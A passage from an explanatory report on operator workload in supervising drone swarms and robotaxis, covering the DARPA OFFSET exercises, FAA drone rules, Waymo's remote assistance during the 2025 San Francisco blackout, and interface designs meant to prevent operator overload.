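Even an accurate workload figure would not show how well the swarm performed. The commanders completed their missions, but Adams and colleagues did not compare the swarm's results during overload with its results at other times. They also did not vary how often the commander stepped in, or make the swarm do badly to see whether the commander then gave more orders. The low figure is therefore not evidence against the loop that Clare proposed.

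### What the commanders were doing before overload

Overload tended to occur when a commander was creating several new orders or trying to work out which vehicles were available. Both happened on 16 November, when important visitors watched the first 35 minutes of the shift and the team wanted to launch everything at once and keep as many vehicles moving as possible. During the visit, 16% of the estimates reached overload, compared with 5% afterwards.

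Launching so many vehicles together caused a traffic jam. Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, explains that the launch zone grew between exercises, but not necessarily in proportion to the swarm, and that satellite positioning errors reduced the usable space. Blocked vehicles try to free themselves, and commanders normally let them. With visitors watching, however, the commander began issuing new orders within minutes to free the blocked vehicles and get more of them into the air, and estimated workload rose. Later orders to larger groups caused further blockages.

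This looks like part of Clare's loop, since visible trouble led to interventions that added to the commander's work and sometimes caused more trouble. But the commander was under pressure to put on a good show, which is different from losing trust in the automation. The extra orders may also have got vehicles moving sooner than they would have on their own.

Before the final joint shifts, the highest estimate of the exercise, 70 out of 100, came a few minutes into the same visit. The commander was trying to find out which vehicles were still blocked and whether those flying back had finished their tasks or been hit. After the visitors left, a similar check of which vehicles were active, disabled or low on battery coincided with more than three and a half minutes of continuous overload. Measuring utilization only by commands would have left out much of this work.

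The longest period of overload came the next day and lasted just over four minutes. The network had been failing, the team was restarting the system with 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander was trying to issue orders that would not go through.

One commander described feeling "red lined" when they could not trust the software to choose vehicles for a task. It would assign real and simulated drones to the same order, and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew, so the commander had to select the simulated drones one by one. This supports the idea that distrust adds to workload, but the distrust was justified, and there is no sign that the extra care made the swarm perform worse.

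### Why the number of vehicles is a poor guide

The table compares some of the shifts. A different commander ran each of the two shifts with 26 vehicles.

| Shift | Vehicles | Estimates in overload | Commander's average rating, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 13:00 | 80 simulated | 0.9% | 28 |
| 11 November, 15:00 | 26 simulated | 9.5% | 22 |
| 11 November, 16:30 | 26 simulated | 0% | 28 |
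| 16 November, 10:00 | 91 real, 30 simulated | 7.7% | 44 |
| 17 November, 14:00 | 31 real | 0% | 27 |
| 18 November, 13:30 | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0% | 38 |

The estimates show no clear link with the number of vehicles, but the commanders' ratings do. The ratings averaged between 22 and 29 in the four shifts with about 30 vehicles or fewer, and between 28 and 44 in the others. They rose by only about a third when there were several times as many vehicles. In the last shift, two commanders shared the swarm, and the figures are for one of them. That commander said sharing lowered their workload, while the other, whose workload was not measured, said it raised theirs because they had to coordinate.

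A simple calculation shows why the number matters less than one might expect:

share of time busy = number of vehicles × needs per vehicle per hour × hours per need

If each of 100 robots needs the operator for 30 seconds every two hours, the operator is busy 42% of the time. If each of four drones needs three minutes of help every 15 minutes, the operator is busy 80% of the time. The fan-out formula uses much the same quantities.

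This average can look safe even when the operator cannot keep up. If four engines fail in the same minute and each takes three minutes to deal with, the last aircraft waits nine minutes for help and may have crashed by then. Yet the operator spends only 12 minutes of that hour on the failures, or 20%. Independent faults rarely coincide, but a storm or a network failure can affect many vehicles at once. During one OFFSET shift in strong gusts, drones of one type began falling from the sky while the commander had no up-to-date positions and could not yet order the others home.

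A later study also suggests that timing matters more than the number of aircraft. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* (2025) describes certified pilots who each supervised four simulated firefighting aircraft while following radio instructions. Although they had as many aircraft as the ScanEagle operators, they managed well even in complex situations. But their performance fell when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially when two entered the area at the same time from distant places.

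The operator's workload also depends on whether one command can direct a whole group. If an order takes 20 seconds, a commander can send out 60 drones with one group order in that time, but needs 20 minutes to instruct them individually. In OFFSET, the commander could name a building and let the software choose suitable drones nearby. Both commanders said having to select particular vehicles increased their workload, and one added that it left no attention for higher-level decisions.

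Group orders are little help when one aircraft has a failing engine and another is climbing out of control, because each needs a different response. An operator with four ScanEagles in trouble also could not safely ignore any of them, whereas an OFFSET commander could ignore several vehicles for a while without failing the mission. Most OFFSET vehicles cost a few thousand dollars or less, and a drone disabled by an enemy tag flew back by itself.

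### What the ASSURE project found

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) needs to know how many drones one person can supervise safely, so it funded a project called A26 at ASSURE, an alliance of universities that studies drones for the agency. The final report, *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), whose first author is also Adams, covers about 100 earlier studies. None of them was a field trial with drones flying the kinds of missions that operators intend to fly, and many relied on people's own ratings of their workload.

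The team then simulated a supervisor doing two jobs. In one, the supervisor watched up to 100 delivery drones, each flying independently. In the other, up to 11 drones worked together to fight wildfires by lighting controlled fires along a ridge. The wildfire job involved fewer drones but nearly twice as many different tasks for the supervisor.

In the delivery simulations, the number of drones and the number launched together often had the largest effects on workload, but most effects were small, partly because of how the team modelled workload. The modelling software normally adds the same workload for every drone. The team considered this unrealistic and used a logarithmic curve, so that going from 50 drones to 100 adds no more workload than going from five to ten. Because the team assumed this levelling off, the simulations cannot show that it happens in reality. In the wildfire simulations,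 the number of drones was the main influence on workload, while lack of sleep mostly made tasks take longer.

When something went wrong, the supervisor's workload depended heavily on who had to deal with it. Handing the affected drone to a colleague added little work, while personally handling a lost connection or a collision added more. An emergency that forced drones to land lowered workload, because the supervisor had fewer to watch, but it also stopped deliveries. This is a good reason not to use workload as a measure of performance.

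The simulated supervisor also handled each emergency to the end before returning to the other drones, so the model leaves out the divided attention that ScanEagle operators found difficult. ASSURE had planned tests with people but dropped them in September 2021 to make room for more modelling, partly because no suitable system was available. The project ended with a list of questions that the FAA would have to settle before it could write substantial rules.

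### Limits on drones per operator

US rules for small commercial drones, known as Part 107, forbid one person to fly several at once, though some companies operate under waivers or exemptions. In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. DroneXL (2025), a drone news site, explains that the agency expects most of these flights to be autonomous, with very little involvement from the supervisor.

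According to the law firm Pillsbury, the FAA would decide case by case whether to allow a plan to fly multiple drones, so the proposal would not replace the ban with a single limit for everyone. Companies would have an operations supervisor in charge of overall safety and flight coordinators to monitor individual flights. SkyTrade's *Drone LawExpert Guide* adds that a flight would need a coordinator only if the drone manufacturer's instructions required one.

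The proposal limits fleet size. The FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* describes permits for lower-risk companies with limited fleets, and FLYING Magazine's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* notes that larger fleets would need a more demanding certificate. These limits apply to the company and do not determine how many drones each person supervises, so a company with 50 drones in the air might have one coordinator or ten.

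DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, calculated that the final rule was due by 2 April 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the rule was still under federal review on 3 December, with a December deadline approaching.

Deciding case by case makes sense if the number of drones is a poor guide to workload. But the FAA would need to see how an operator copes when several drones need help at once. A company could show low average workload over months of routine flights without testing that.

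## Robotaxi remote assistance during the 2025 San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo had hundreds of driverless taxis in the affected area. The taxis sent requests for help faster than the company's remote operators could answer, and some stood still at dark intersections while they waited. The operators were overloaded even though none had chosen to step in more often.

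### How a robotaxi requests help

A robotaxi drives itself, and remote assistants answer its requests for information or advice. Aurora (2026), a driverless truck company, described such an arrangement to US Senator Edward Markey, who had questioned seven companies about their remote staff. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the car's software sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. A free assistant with the right certification then might check whether a cabin is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle, though the software can reject the advice. This usually takes seconds, after which the assistant returns to a shared pool to await a request from any car.

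Waymo's assistants do not watch particular cars, so they cannot see one doing badly and decide to intervene, as Clare's operators could, and nearly all their work is prompted. They also cannot drive the cars, although a specialist team can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour. As of February 2026, the team had done this only in training. Tesla gives its staff more control, letting them drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers.

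The same report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. If assistants hurried to handle a surge of requests, they might get traffic moving sooner but make more mistakes of this kind.

### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

About 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The figures date from 17 February 2026, two months after the blackout. About half the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan, and half in the Philippines.

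The ratio does not show how many cars one person can support, because the 3,000 include cars that are parked or charging. Waymo's weekly figures better indicate how little human help an ordinary ride needs. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock takes about 11,800 hours of work a week. The cars provide 400,000 rides in that time, so the assistants could spend an average of at most 1.8 minutes on each. Waymo also says that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an assistant answers.

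As with drones, the load depends on how often each vehicle needs help. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their assistants intervene. An assistant who answers 60 requests an hour can support 30 cars that each need help twice an hour, but only five that each need it every five minutes. A ratio of cars to assistants that works on an ordinary day could be far too high when every car meets one dark traffic signal after another.

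### The evening of 20 December

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its service, and they had worked during smaller outages.

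The timeline below draws on a filing by Waymo (2026) and SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote for itself and the city's emergency services. Both were sent to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 14:20 | Firefighters arrive at the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
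| About 15:00 | Waymo begins returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise well above normal and replies slow down |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out and gets stuck on the way because of a disabled Waymo car |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives the most reports of trouble with driverless cars |

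Waymo said in its filing that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. City records show that emergency dispatchers were calling the company's hotline from about 15:00, but do not show whether dark signals caused those early problems.

Waymo had 829 cars in the blackout area at some point between noon and 23:00. They logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of about two per car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars. Waymo says the total includes stops caused by heavy traffic and other drivers.

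The company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, fewer than one in four crossings would have included a long stop. In more than 96% of the long stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Crews had to retrieve the other cars, about 60 in total.

A minority of crossings still caused disruption. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. The city identified 42 incidents with driverless cars between 14:00 and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, and another Waymo car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building.

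The city thinks these counts are too low because its staff put emergencies before record-keeping. It also concedes that the harm from stopped cars is hard to separate from the harm from the blackout itself. Many traffic signals were dark, and traffic would have been bad even without robotaxis.

Dispatchers also had trouble reaching Waymo by phone. They made 31 calls to its hotline that took 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Waymo later told city supervisors that the surge in requests had also delayed hotline answers. The blackout was probably not the only reason, because the hotline had also failed in June 2025, when five calls lasting 38 minutes brought no effective response. When the ambulance lost 40 minutes, the city was already waiting for a crew to come and move the car, so that delay does not measure how slowly the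 remote assistants replied.

### How a short surge leaves a long queue

Waymo has not published the number of requests per minute or the reply times, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 50 assistants each answer two requests a minute, or 100 in total. Normally 60 requests arrive each minute, and the assistants are busy 60% of the time. Then a blackout raises the rate to 180 for half an hour. Every minute, 80 more requests arrive than the assistants can answer, so 2,400 are waiting at the end. If assistants answer them in order, the last car in the queue waits 24 minutes. Once the rate returns to 60, the queue shrinks by 40 a minute and takes another hour to clear.

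| Change to the example | Requests waiting after the surge | Time to clear them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,400 | 60 minutes |
| Ten more assistants | 1,800 | 30 minutes |
| Surge ends after 10 minutes | 800 | 20 minutes |
| A third fewer requests during the surge | 600 | 15 minutes |

Cutting the surge by a third helps more here than hiring 20% more assistants. To avoid any queue through hiring alone, the company would need 90 assistants, who would be busy only a third of the time on an ordinary day.

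Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had problems. The example supports acting early, but suspending rides would not immediately end a surge in assistance requests, because the cars still have to cross dark intersections to reach a depot or parking space. In San Francisco, reports to the city peaked in the two hours after the suspension, which could reflect a lingering queue of requests, cars still on their way to park, or delays before residents called.

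The example exaggerates the length of the queue. A car waiting for an answer presumably does not send the same request again, so 829 cars could not have had 2,400 requests open. The queue would stop growing when every car in the area had stopped. At 100 answers a minute, the last of 829 cars would wait about eight minutes instead of 24, which is still a long time to block an intersection.

### Whether this was the same loop

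In San Francisco, the cars sent the remote assistants requests for help because a single blackout had disabled traffic signals across a large part of the city. The assistants did not choose this workload, unlike the distrustful operators in Clare's loop, who overload themselves with extra work.

Distrust may have influenced Waymo's earlier decision to have cars check with a person before crossing some dark signals. The decision built something like an operator's low trust in the automation into the software in advance. But the rule did not become stricter as traffic got worse that evening, so it could not have been the trust link in a feedback loop.

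The evidence does not suggest that more intervention did harm. Each useful answer got a car moving, so the assistants were intervening too little. The cars depended on answers that came late. On ordinary days, the software usually resolves the problem itself before an assistant replies, but at signals without power, some cars did not move until they got an answer. The assistants therefore probably had to answer a larger share of requests than usual, and the number of requests also rose.

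Rudolph and Repenning's tipping point requires stress to slow people down, and nobody has shown that this happened to Waymo's assistants. A queue would have formed even if each of them had worked at normal speed all evening. Waymo measures its assistants' accuracy and how long they take to handle requests, so the company could check whether either got worse after 17:00.

### Whether stopped cars caused more requests

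The blackout could still have set off a reinforcing loop that had nothing to do with trust:

late replies → stopped cars → more congestion → more requests → later replies

Waymo's accounts support parts of this chain. The company accepts that slow replies contributed to congestion, and says that the 1,593 stops may include some caused by congestion and some in which a car was waiting behind another stationary vehicle. If that vehicle was a Waymo car still waiting for a reply, one late reply would have stopped two cars.

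But the filing does not include the number of stops of this kind or whether the vehicle in front was a robotaxi. A long stop also does not necessarily mean more work for an assistant. The commission's definition covers stops in which a car cannot proceed without outside help, but Waymo points out that only an expert review of each case could show whether help was necessary.

Stopped cars could also have reduced the number of requests, because a car waiting ten minutes at one dark signal can't send a request from the next. This is a balancing loop, but it relieves the assistants by keeping passengers and traffic waiting. The net effect on requests could have been an increase or a decrease, and no public record shows which.

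Answering this question would require the time, place and reason for each request. Dark traffic signals would make requests cluster in time even if no car had delayed another, so timing alone would not be enough. Requests from cars stuck behind other Waymo cars where the signals still worked would be much better evidence for the loop.

### A fleet stops in Wuhan

A second fleet stopped three months later, apparently without a surge of requests. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 20:57, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more in a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune (2026). Police reported no injuries and blamed a "system failure",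 though they were still investigating.

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. No one answered his calls to customer service. About half an hour after the car stopped, a recorded message attributed the stop to a network issue. The 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had probably lost communication with Baidu's central systems.

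If Zhu is right, extra assistants would have made little difference, because they could not have connected to the cars. In San Francisco the connection worked, but there were too few assistants. Each failure apparently had a single cause that affected many cars at once, so a staffing plan that assumed cars would get into difficulty independently would have been wrong in both cities.

### What Waymo changed and what regulators asked

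Waymo's main response was to reduce the demand for help. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context to cross dark signals with fewer requests. It also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in these requests so that staff can act sooner. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives said the company had improved staffing for major incidents, given hotline staff more training, and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first. They would not say how many people it had added for surges, how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have more capacity.

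Fewer confirmation requests should shorten the queue in another blackout, but the cars will cross more dark intersections without a person checking their decision. The safety of this change depends on how often remote assistants caught mistakes during those checks, which Waymo has not published. An earthquake could also produce requests unrelated to traffic signals. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

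In January 2026, the Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how many cars had stopped, for how long and why, how this had affected emergency services, and what the company had done to prevent a repeat. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that a Waymo representative, at a conference on 9 January, acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. The company at first treated its data on stops as confidential, then released the total three weeks later, but not the durations. It maintained that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission needed to address in its new rules.

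San Francisco disagreed and asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet and service area, joint exercises to test them, and data on the number, duration and location of stops. A state law had already given companies until 1 July 2026 to staff a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds. CBT News reported that California's Department of Motor Vehicles was developing rules for remote fleet operators. Markey urged federal safety officials to investigate the companies' remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

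Waymo had applied to serve more of Northern and Southern California. San Diego's transit agency protested that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, and cited the blackout. In May, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo for its procedures during major disruptions. The company described its incident teams and how it would limit the effects and keep riders informed. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that staff could judge only whether the passenger safety plan met existing requirements, because the Department of Motor Vehicles regulates the safety of the cars on public roads. Staff rejected the protest as outside their authority and approved the expansion on 14 August.

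## Designs meant to prevent operator overload

Waymo responded to the San Francisco blackout mainly by making its cars send requests for help less often, which reduces the work that reaches the operator in Clare's loop. Other designs warn operators about trouble they have missed, take over some of their tasks or give them a colleague. Designers have done less about the link between poor performance and distrust, and the comments Clare used to change people's trust made no difference to coverage in his group as a whole. Each experiment on these designs tests only one link of the loop, so a design that passes may not stop the whole loop.

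### Approving actions or vetoing them

Automation that acts unless the operator objects should create less work than automation that waits for approval. Cummings and Mitchell compare something close to these two arrangements in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, using their experiment with 12 people, four simulated drones and four versions of a display. Operators' mission scores rose when they destroyed the right targets and checked the damage, and fell when they hit wrong targets, flew through threat areas or brought drones home late.

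In the session with fewer unexpected events, scores did not differ significantly between the versions. In the harder session, where some events came in groups of two or three within a minute, scores generally fell, and the version that recommended schedule changes did significantly worse than the other three. The version in which drones fired unless the operator objected did no better than a plain table of times. Operators using the version that fired by default had more time to watch the screen and seemed to understand the current situation slightly better (p = 0.084), but were no better at predicting what would happen next.

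Cummings and Mitchell treat the version with recommendations as the closest to approval. But approval probably does not explain its poor scores, because users of the table and the timeline also had to fire the weapons themselves. This version differed from the others in forecasting busy periods. In the harder session, its users asked to change a drone's arrival time 27 times on average, more than users of any other version. Forecasts for the next five minutes were fairly reliable, and forecasts for 10 to 15 minutes ahead were much less reliable, but overloaded operators treated them all as equally likely. A display that faded out the doubtful forecasts might have prevented many of these requests.

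Earlier experiments by Ruff and colleagues, which Cummings and Mitchell cite, also do not settle the choice. With up to four drones, approval gave the best performance in one study, but a later study found no difference.

The main objection to vetoes is that the system acts unless the operator objects. In this experiment, commanders sometimes cancelled a target by chat message. An operator who missed the message and had to fire by hand might run out of time before reaching that target, but with vetoes the drone would fire on schedule. Operators destroyed eight wrong targets, seven of them in the harder session. Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias, the habit of accepting a computer's decision without looking for evidence against it. Users of the veto version made more of these mistakes than users of the timeline or the recommendations, but so did users of the plain table, who had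 no automation to rely on for firing. The differences were not significant, and missed messages could explain the mistakes in both groups. Vetoes still seem better suited to surveillance, where a wrong decision wastes a few minutes, than to weapons.

Operators can also reduce their workload by ignoring some of their vehicles. One overloaded operator attended to only two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to keep up with all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes, missed six targets and sent a drone through a threat area. Two cases are too few to prove that ignoring some vehicles is better, but a designer could make doing so safer by giving the operator a quick way to park a drone.

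### Spacing out the prompts

Software can delay prompts until the operator has time for them, as Savla and Frazzoli's release rule does. Whether this lowers total workload depends on how operators use the time it frees.

Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, used a much slower version of the MIT simulation. Vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map, and only four targets appeared in four hours. The software prompted each of 30 people to replan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Required work took up 2.4% of the time for those prompted most often and 1.6% for those prompted least often. Yet total utilization averaged 11.4% and did not differ significantly between the groups. Operators had also done search tasks, replans and edits that nobody had asked for.

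The extra work did not risk overloading these operators, whose utilization was far below 70%. Operators who are already busy may well prefer a rest to more work. But if a distrustful operator uses the free time to intervene more, spacing out the prompts will do little to break Clare's loop.

### Too little to do

The usual objection to reducing an operator's work is that bored people stop paying attention. Hart's participants sat three to a room, each with their own mission, and had internet access, magazines and snacks. Video recordings showed them focused on the mission 34% of the time, doing something else while still watching it 22% of the time, and completely distracted 44% of the time. Focus declined over the first three hours and then levelled off. Participants knew a camera was recording them and that the best performer could win a $250 gift card, so attention on a routine night shift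 might be worse.

Performance varied widely but did not collapse. More than a third of the participants destroyed both hostile targets, and five destroyed neither. In the earlier 10-minute missions, every participant destroyed between one and four of the five hostile targets. Hart concludes that low workload does not necessarily lower performance. The comparison favors the quiet missions, though, because destroying two targets in four hours is easier than destroying five in ten minutes. Having only two targets also makes perfect and zero scores more likely.

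The best performer looked focused 75% of the time. The runner-up spent about two hours in a political argument but turned back to the mission about 42 times an hour. A look every minute and a half was enough with vehicles this slow, but it might not be for a drone with a failing engine. Hart's operators dealt with targets, messages and prompts but not with vehicle breakdowns, so the experiment hardly tests the greatest danger of boredom, which is that an operator misses a rare failure.

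In the same missions, busier operators found targets and destroyed hostile ones more successfully, but their vehicles tracked known targets for less of the time. Each additional percentage point of utilization was associated with a 0.64-point drop in tracking. Hart thinks that operators interrupted the automation, which tracked best when they left it alone. The cause could also run the other way, since operators have good reason to step in when their vehicles lose a target.

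Hart suggests that software could give operators extra tasks when they have too little to do. These tasks would have to be easy to drop when something went wrong.

### Warning the operator before a failure

Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues (2014) adapted the fan-out formula into a warning system in *Dynamic Operator Overload*. Their model predicts, moment by moment, whether the operator will fail to protect a particular drone, rather than how many vehicles the operator can handle.

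The operator supervises five drones that fly in straight lines to their targets. The map has 18 hazard areas, and one of them jumps to a new place every four seconds, so a safe route can suddenly become dangerous. The operator then has to add a waypoint or choose another target. In *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation*, Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues base each of the model's three inputs on part of the fan-out formula.

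| Part of the fan-out formula | Input to the model |
|---|---|
| Neglect time | Time from when the drone's path first crosses a hazard until the drone would reach it |
| Wait from lost awareness | How long the operator takes to look at the objects involved |
| Queue wait | How many times the operator's gaze rests on unrelated objects |

Two of the model's inputs come from an eye tracker. Every half-second, the model calculates the probability of damage, and if it is high enough, the hazard flashes blue. In one experiment, the warning came an average of 27 seconds before the drone could reach the hazard. Breslow and colleagues found that the warnings halved the rate of damage and that the model also worked well on variants of the task.

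Despite its name, the model does not measure workload. An operator who is looking at the wrong part of the screen out of boredom can trigger the same warning as one who has too much to do. Both need the warning, but a manager could not use the number of warnings to measure overload.

The benefit depends on warning about the right hazard. Gartenberg and colleagues divided 22 participants into two groups. One group received the model's warnings, and the other received warnings at the same moments but about randomly chosen hazards. Drones were damaged 1.9 times per 10-minute session with the model's warnings and 4.0 times with random ones. Participants looked at 61% of the model's warnings but 25% of the random ones, apparently because they had learned to ignore the random warnings. No group worked without warnings, so the experiment cannot show whether random warnings are worse than none.

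False alarms are hard to avoid when failures are rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 risky situations would end in damage, and a model catches 90% of these but also raises an alarm in 5% of the harmless ones. The operator then gets 18 useful warnings and 49 false ones. If checking a false alarm takes 10 seconds, checking all 49 takes about eight minutes. This is a problem because the system is meant for operators who have no time to spare.

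A simpler warning may work as well as one based on eye tracking. In a second experiment, Gartenberg and colleagues compared the eye-tracking model with a rule that needed only the drones' routes. The rule made a hazard flash as soon as a drone's path crossed it, an average of 41 seconds before possible contact. Among 45 participants, drones suffered damage 2.7 times per session with the rule and 3.8 times with the model, but the difference was not significant.

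The two kinds of warning led to different mistakes. With the earlier warning, participants looked at the hazard and then turned to something else 12 times on average, compared with five times with the later one. Sometimes they didn't return in time. With the later warning, they were somewhat more likely never to look at the hazard (p = 0.07). Gartenberg and colleagues suggest late warnings for complex work that strains memory and early ones for simpler work. A designer could also combine them by marking the hazard faintly at first and making it flash if the operator hasn't acted.

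### What alerts do to attention

Alerts can make operators quicker but less aware of everything else. In *Show Me What's Wrong*, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) had people at Aalborg University supervise three or six simulated robots for two and a half minutes at a time. Every five seconds, one robot began to drift off its planned path. Six seconds later, it either corrected itself or stopped, unless the operator redirected it first. In half the missions, a warning icon appeared beside the drifting robot's name in a list, while in the rest the operator had to spot the drift on the map.

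The alerts helped most with six robots. The median number of stops fell from two to zero (p = 0.016), and the 21 participants included in the analysis reacted about two seconds faster. With three robots, they reacted only about one second faster, and the number of stops did not change significantly.

More than half of the participants said they used the map mainly for redirecting robots when they had alerts. Bahodi and colleagues warn that people who watch only the list lose their overview of the robots. The scoring encouraged this, because participants earned points for keeping robots on their paths but not for knowing where the robots were relative to one another. In a real mission, an operator with no overview might miss two drones heading for the same place if neither had triggered an alert. Several participants suggested putting the warnings on the map itself, which would at least keep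 people looking at it.

The alerts also led to some unnecessary interventions. With six robots and no alerts, a median of 18% of the drifting robots recovered on their own. With alerts, the median was zero, because operators usually redirected the robots first. About 81% of participants said they would rather correct a robot by hand than wait to see whether it would recover. One participant asked for an estimate of how likely a robot was to correct itself. Such an estimate could save an overloaded operator some work if it were accurate and quick to read.

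Participants also rated the robots as more capable when they supervised six, and some said they were more willing to let the robots correct themselves. This resembles an effect that Clare left out of CHAS, in which busy people ease their workload by relying more on the automation. But each robot drifted half as often when there were six, because the total number of problems stayed the same. The higher ratings may have come from each robot behaving better rather than from the heavier workload.

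An alert that appears only when the operator has missed something should cause fewer interruptions. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar tested this in *Eyes on the Mission* (2026) with 25 students, most of whom had military ties. Each acted as a commander protecting a convoy with the help of three simulated drone operators. An eye tracker followed the commander's gaze on the main map. If the commander did not look at the right part of the screen within three seconds of an important change, such as the loss of a drone, the software displayed a message, changed a colour or made a box blink. Twice in each mission, the experimenters took the commander away to do another task. The commander then had to catch up and make a decision.

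Commanders performed significantly better with the alerts than without them, yet 88% said they hadn't noticed the alerts. This suggests that the alerts weren't distracting. It also makes it harder to tell how they helped, though people can respond to a colour change without remembering it later. The experiment tested recovery from interruptions more than overload, and because the simulated operators flew the drones, the commander had less to do than a person controlling all three alone.

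Eye trackers have practical problems too. *Eye-tracking analysis to assess the mental load of unmanned aerial system operators* (Russo, Cardoso Junior and Villani, 2025) reviews research on using them to measure workload. In the experiments by Gartenberg's and Jei's teams, the researchers lost some or all of the data from 16 of 106 participants because of poor calibration or failed recordings. A control room can't exclude operators the way a study can exclude participants, because its alerts have to work for everyone on the shift.

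### Automation that steps in

Software could also take over a task when the operator falls behind. This is called adaptive automation. It adds a balancing loop in which poor performance triggers help, which frees the operator's attention and lets performance recover.

In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser (2009) tested adaptive automation with people supervising simulated air and ground vehicles. The software measured how well each person noticed changes on a busy display and switched on automatic target recognition if their accuracy fell below a threshold. People noticed more changes and reported lower workload this way than when target recognition was always on, and both approaches were better than no help.

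Because poor performance triggers the help, it comes only after something has gone wrong. The software also can't detect why performance fell, so a bored operator who has stopped watching would get the same help as an overloaded one and would then have even less to do.

Automation that switches itself on can also surprise operators, who may repeat a task the software has already taken over, or leave one undone because they wrongly think it has. One remedy is for the software to suggest the automation before turning it on. In *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, participants performed significantly better during automated periods when the computer had suggested the automation than when it had imposed it. But a suggestion is one more prompt for an operator who is already behind. A designer might have the software make the suggestion while the operator still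 has time to answer, and agree in advance on what it should do if the operator doesn't respond.

A milder adaptation changes only the display. In *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*, Lim and Choi (2019) describe a system for six drones that enter and leave mission areas. During each visit, the operator looks for a target in a photograph and clicks a button before the drone leaves. The adaptive version shows the time remaining, turns parts of the screen red when little is left, and recommends which drone to deal with first.

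The recommendation took into account the operator's gaze, the time each drone had left and the operator's usual speed. Suppose each job takes 3 seconds, and one drone has 2 seconds left while another has 4. The operator can't finish the first drone's job in time, so it is better to start with the second. If the drones have 4 and 7 seconds left, the operator can finish both by starting with the more urgent one.

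With the adaptive version, 30 people took 2.9 seconds per job instead of 3.2 and completed 97.3% of 170 jobs instead of 95.4%, or about three more jobs. These gains were statistically significant but small. Practice might account for some of them, because people used the conventional system first according to the description of the procedure, although the order was random according to the results section. People's pupils were also 3% smaller with the adaptive version, which Lim and Choi interpret as a sign of lower workload. But the adaptive version also changed the colours on the screen, and pupils respond to light.

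Participants rated the colour change in the drone's control panel the most helpful feature, at 1.27 on average, where zero meant that a feature made no difference. They rated the recommendation of which drone to help first at only 0.40. As with the warnings about hazards, simple information about time seems to have been at least as useful as software that tracked the operator's eyes. Neither version took over any of the work, so the experiment does not show how operators would react to one that did.

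### A second operator

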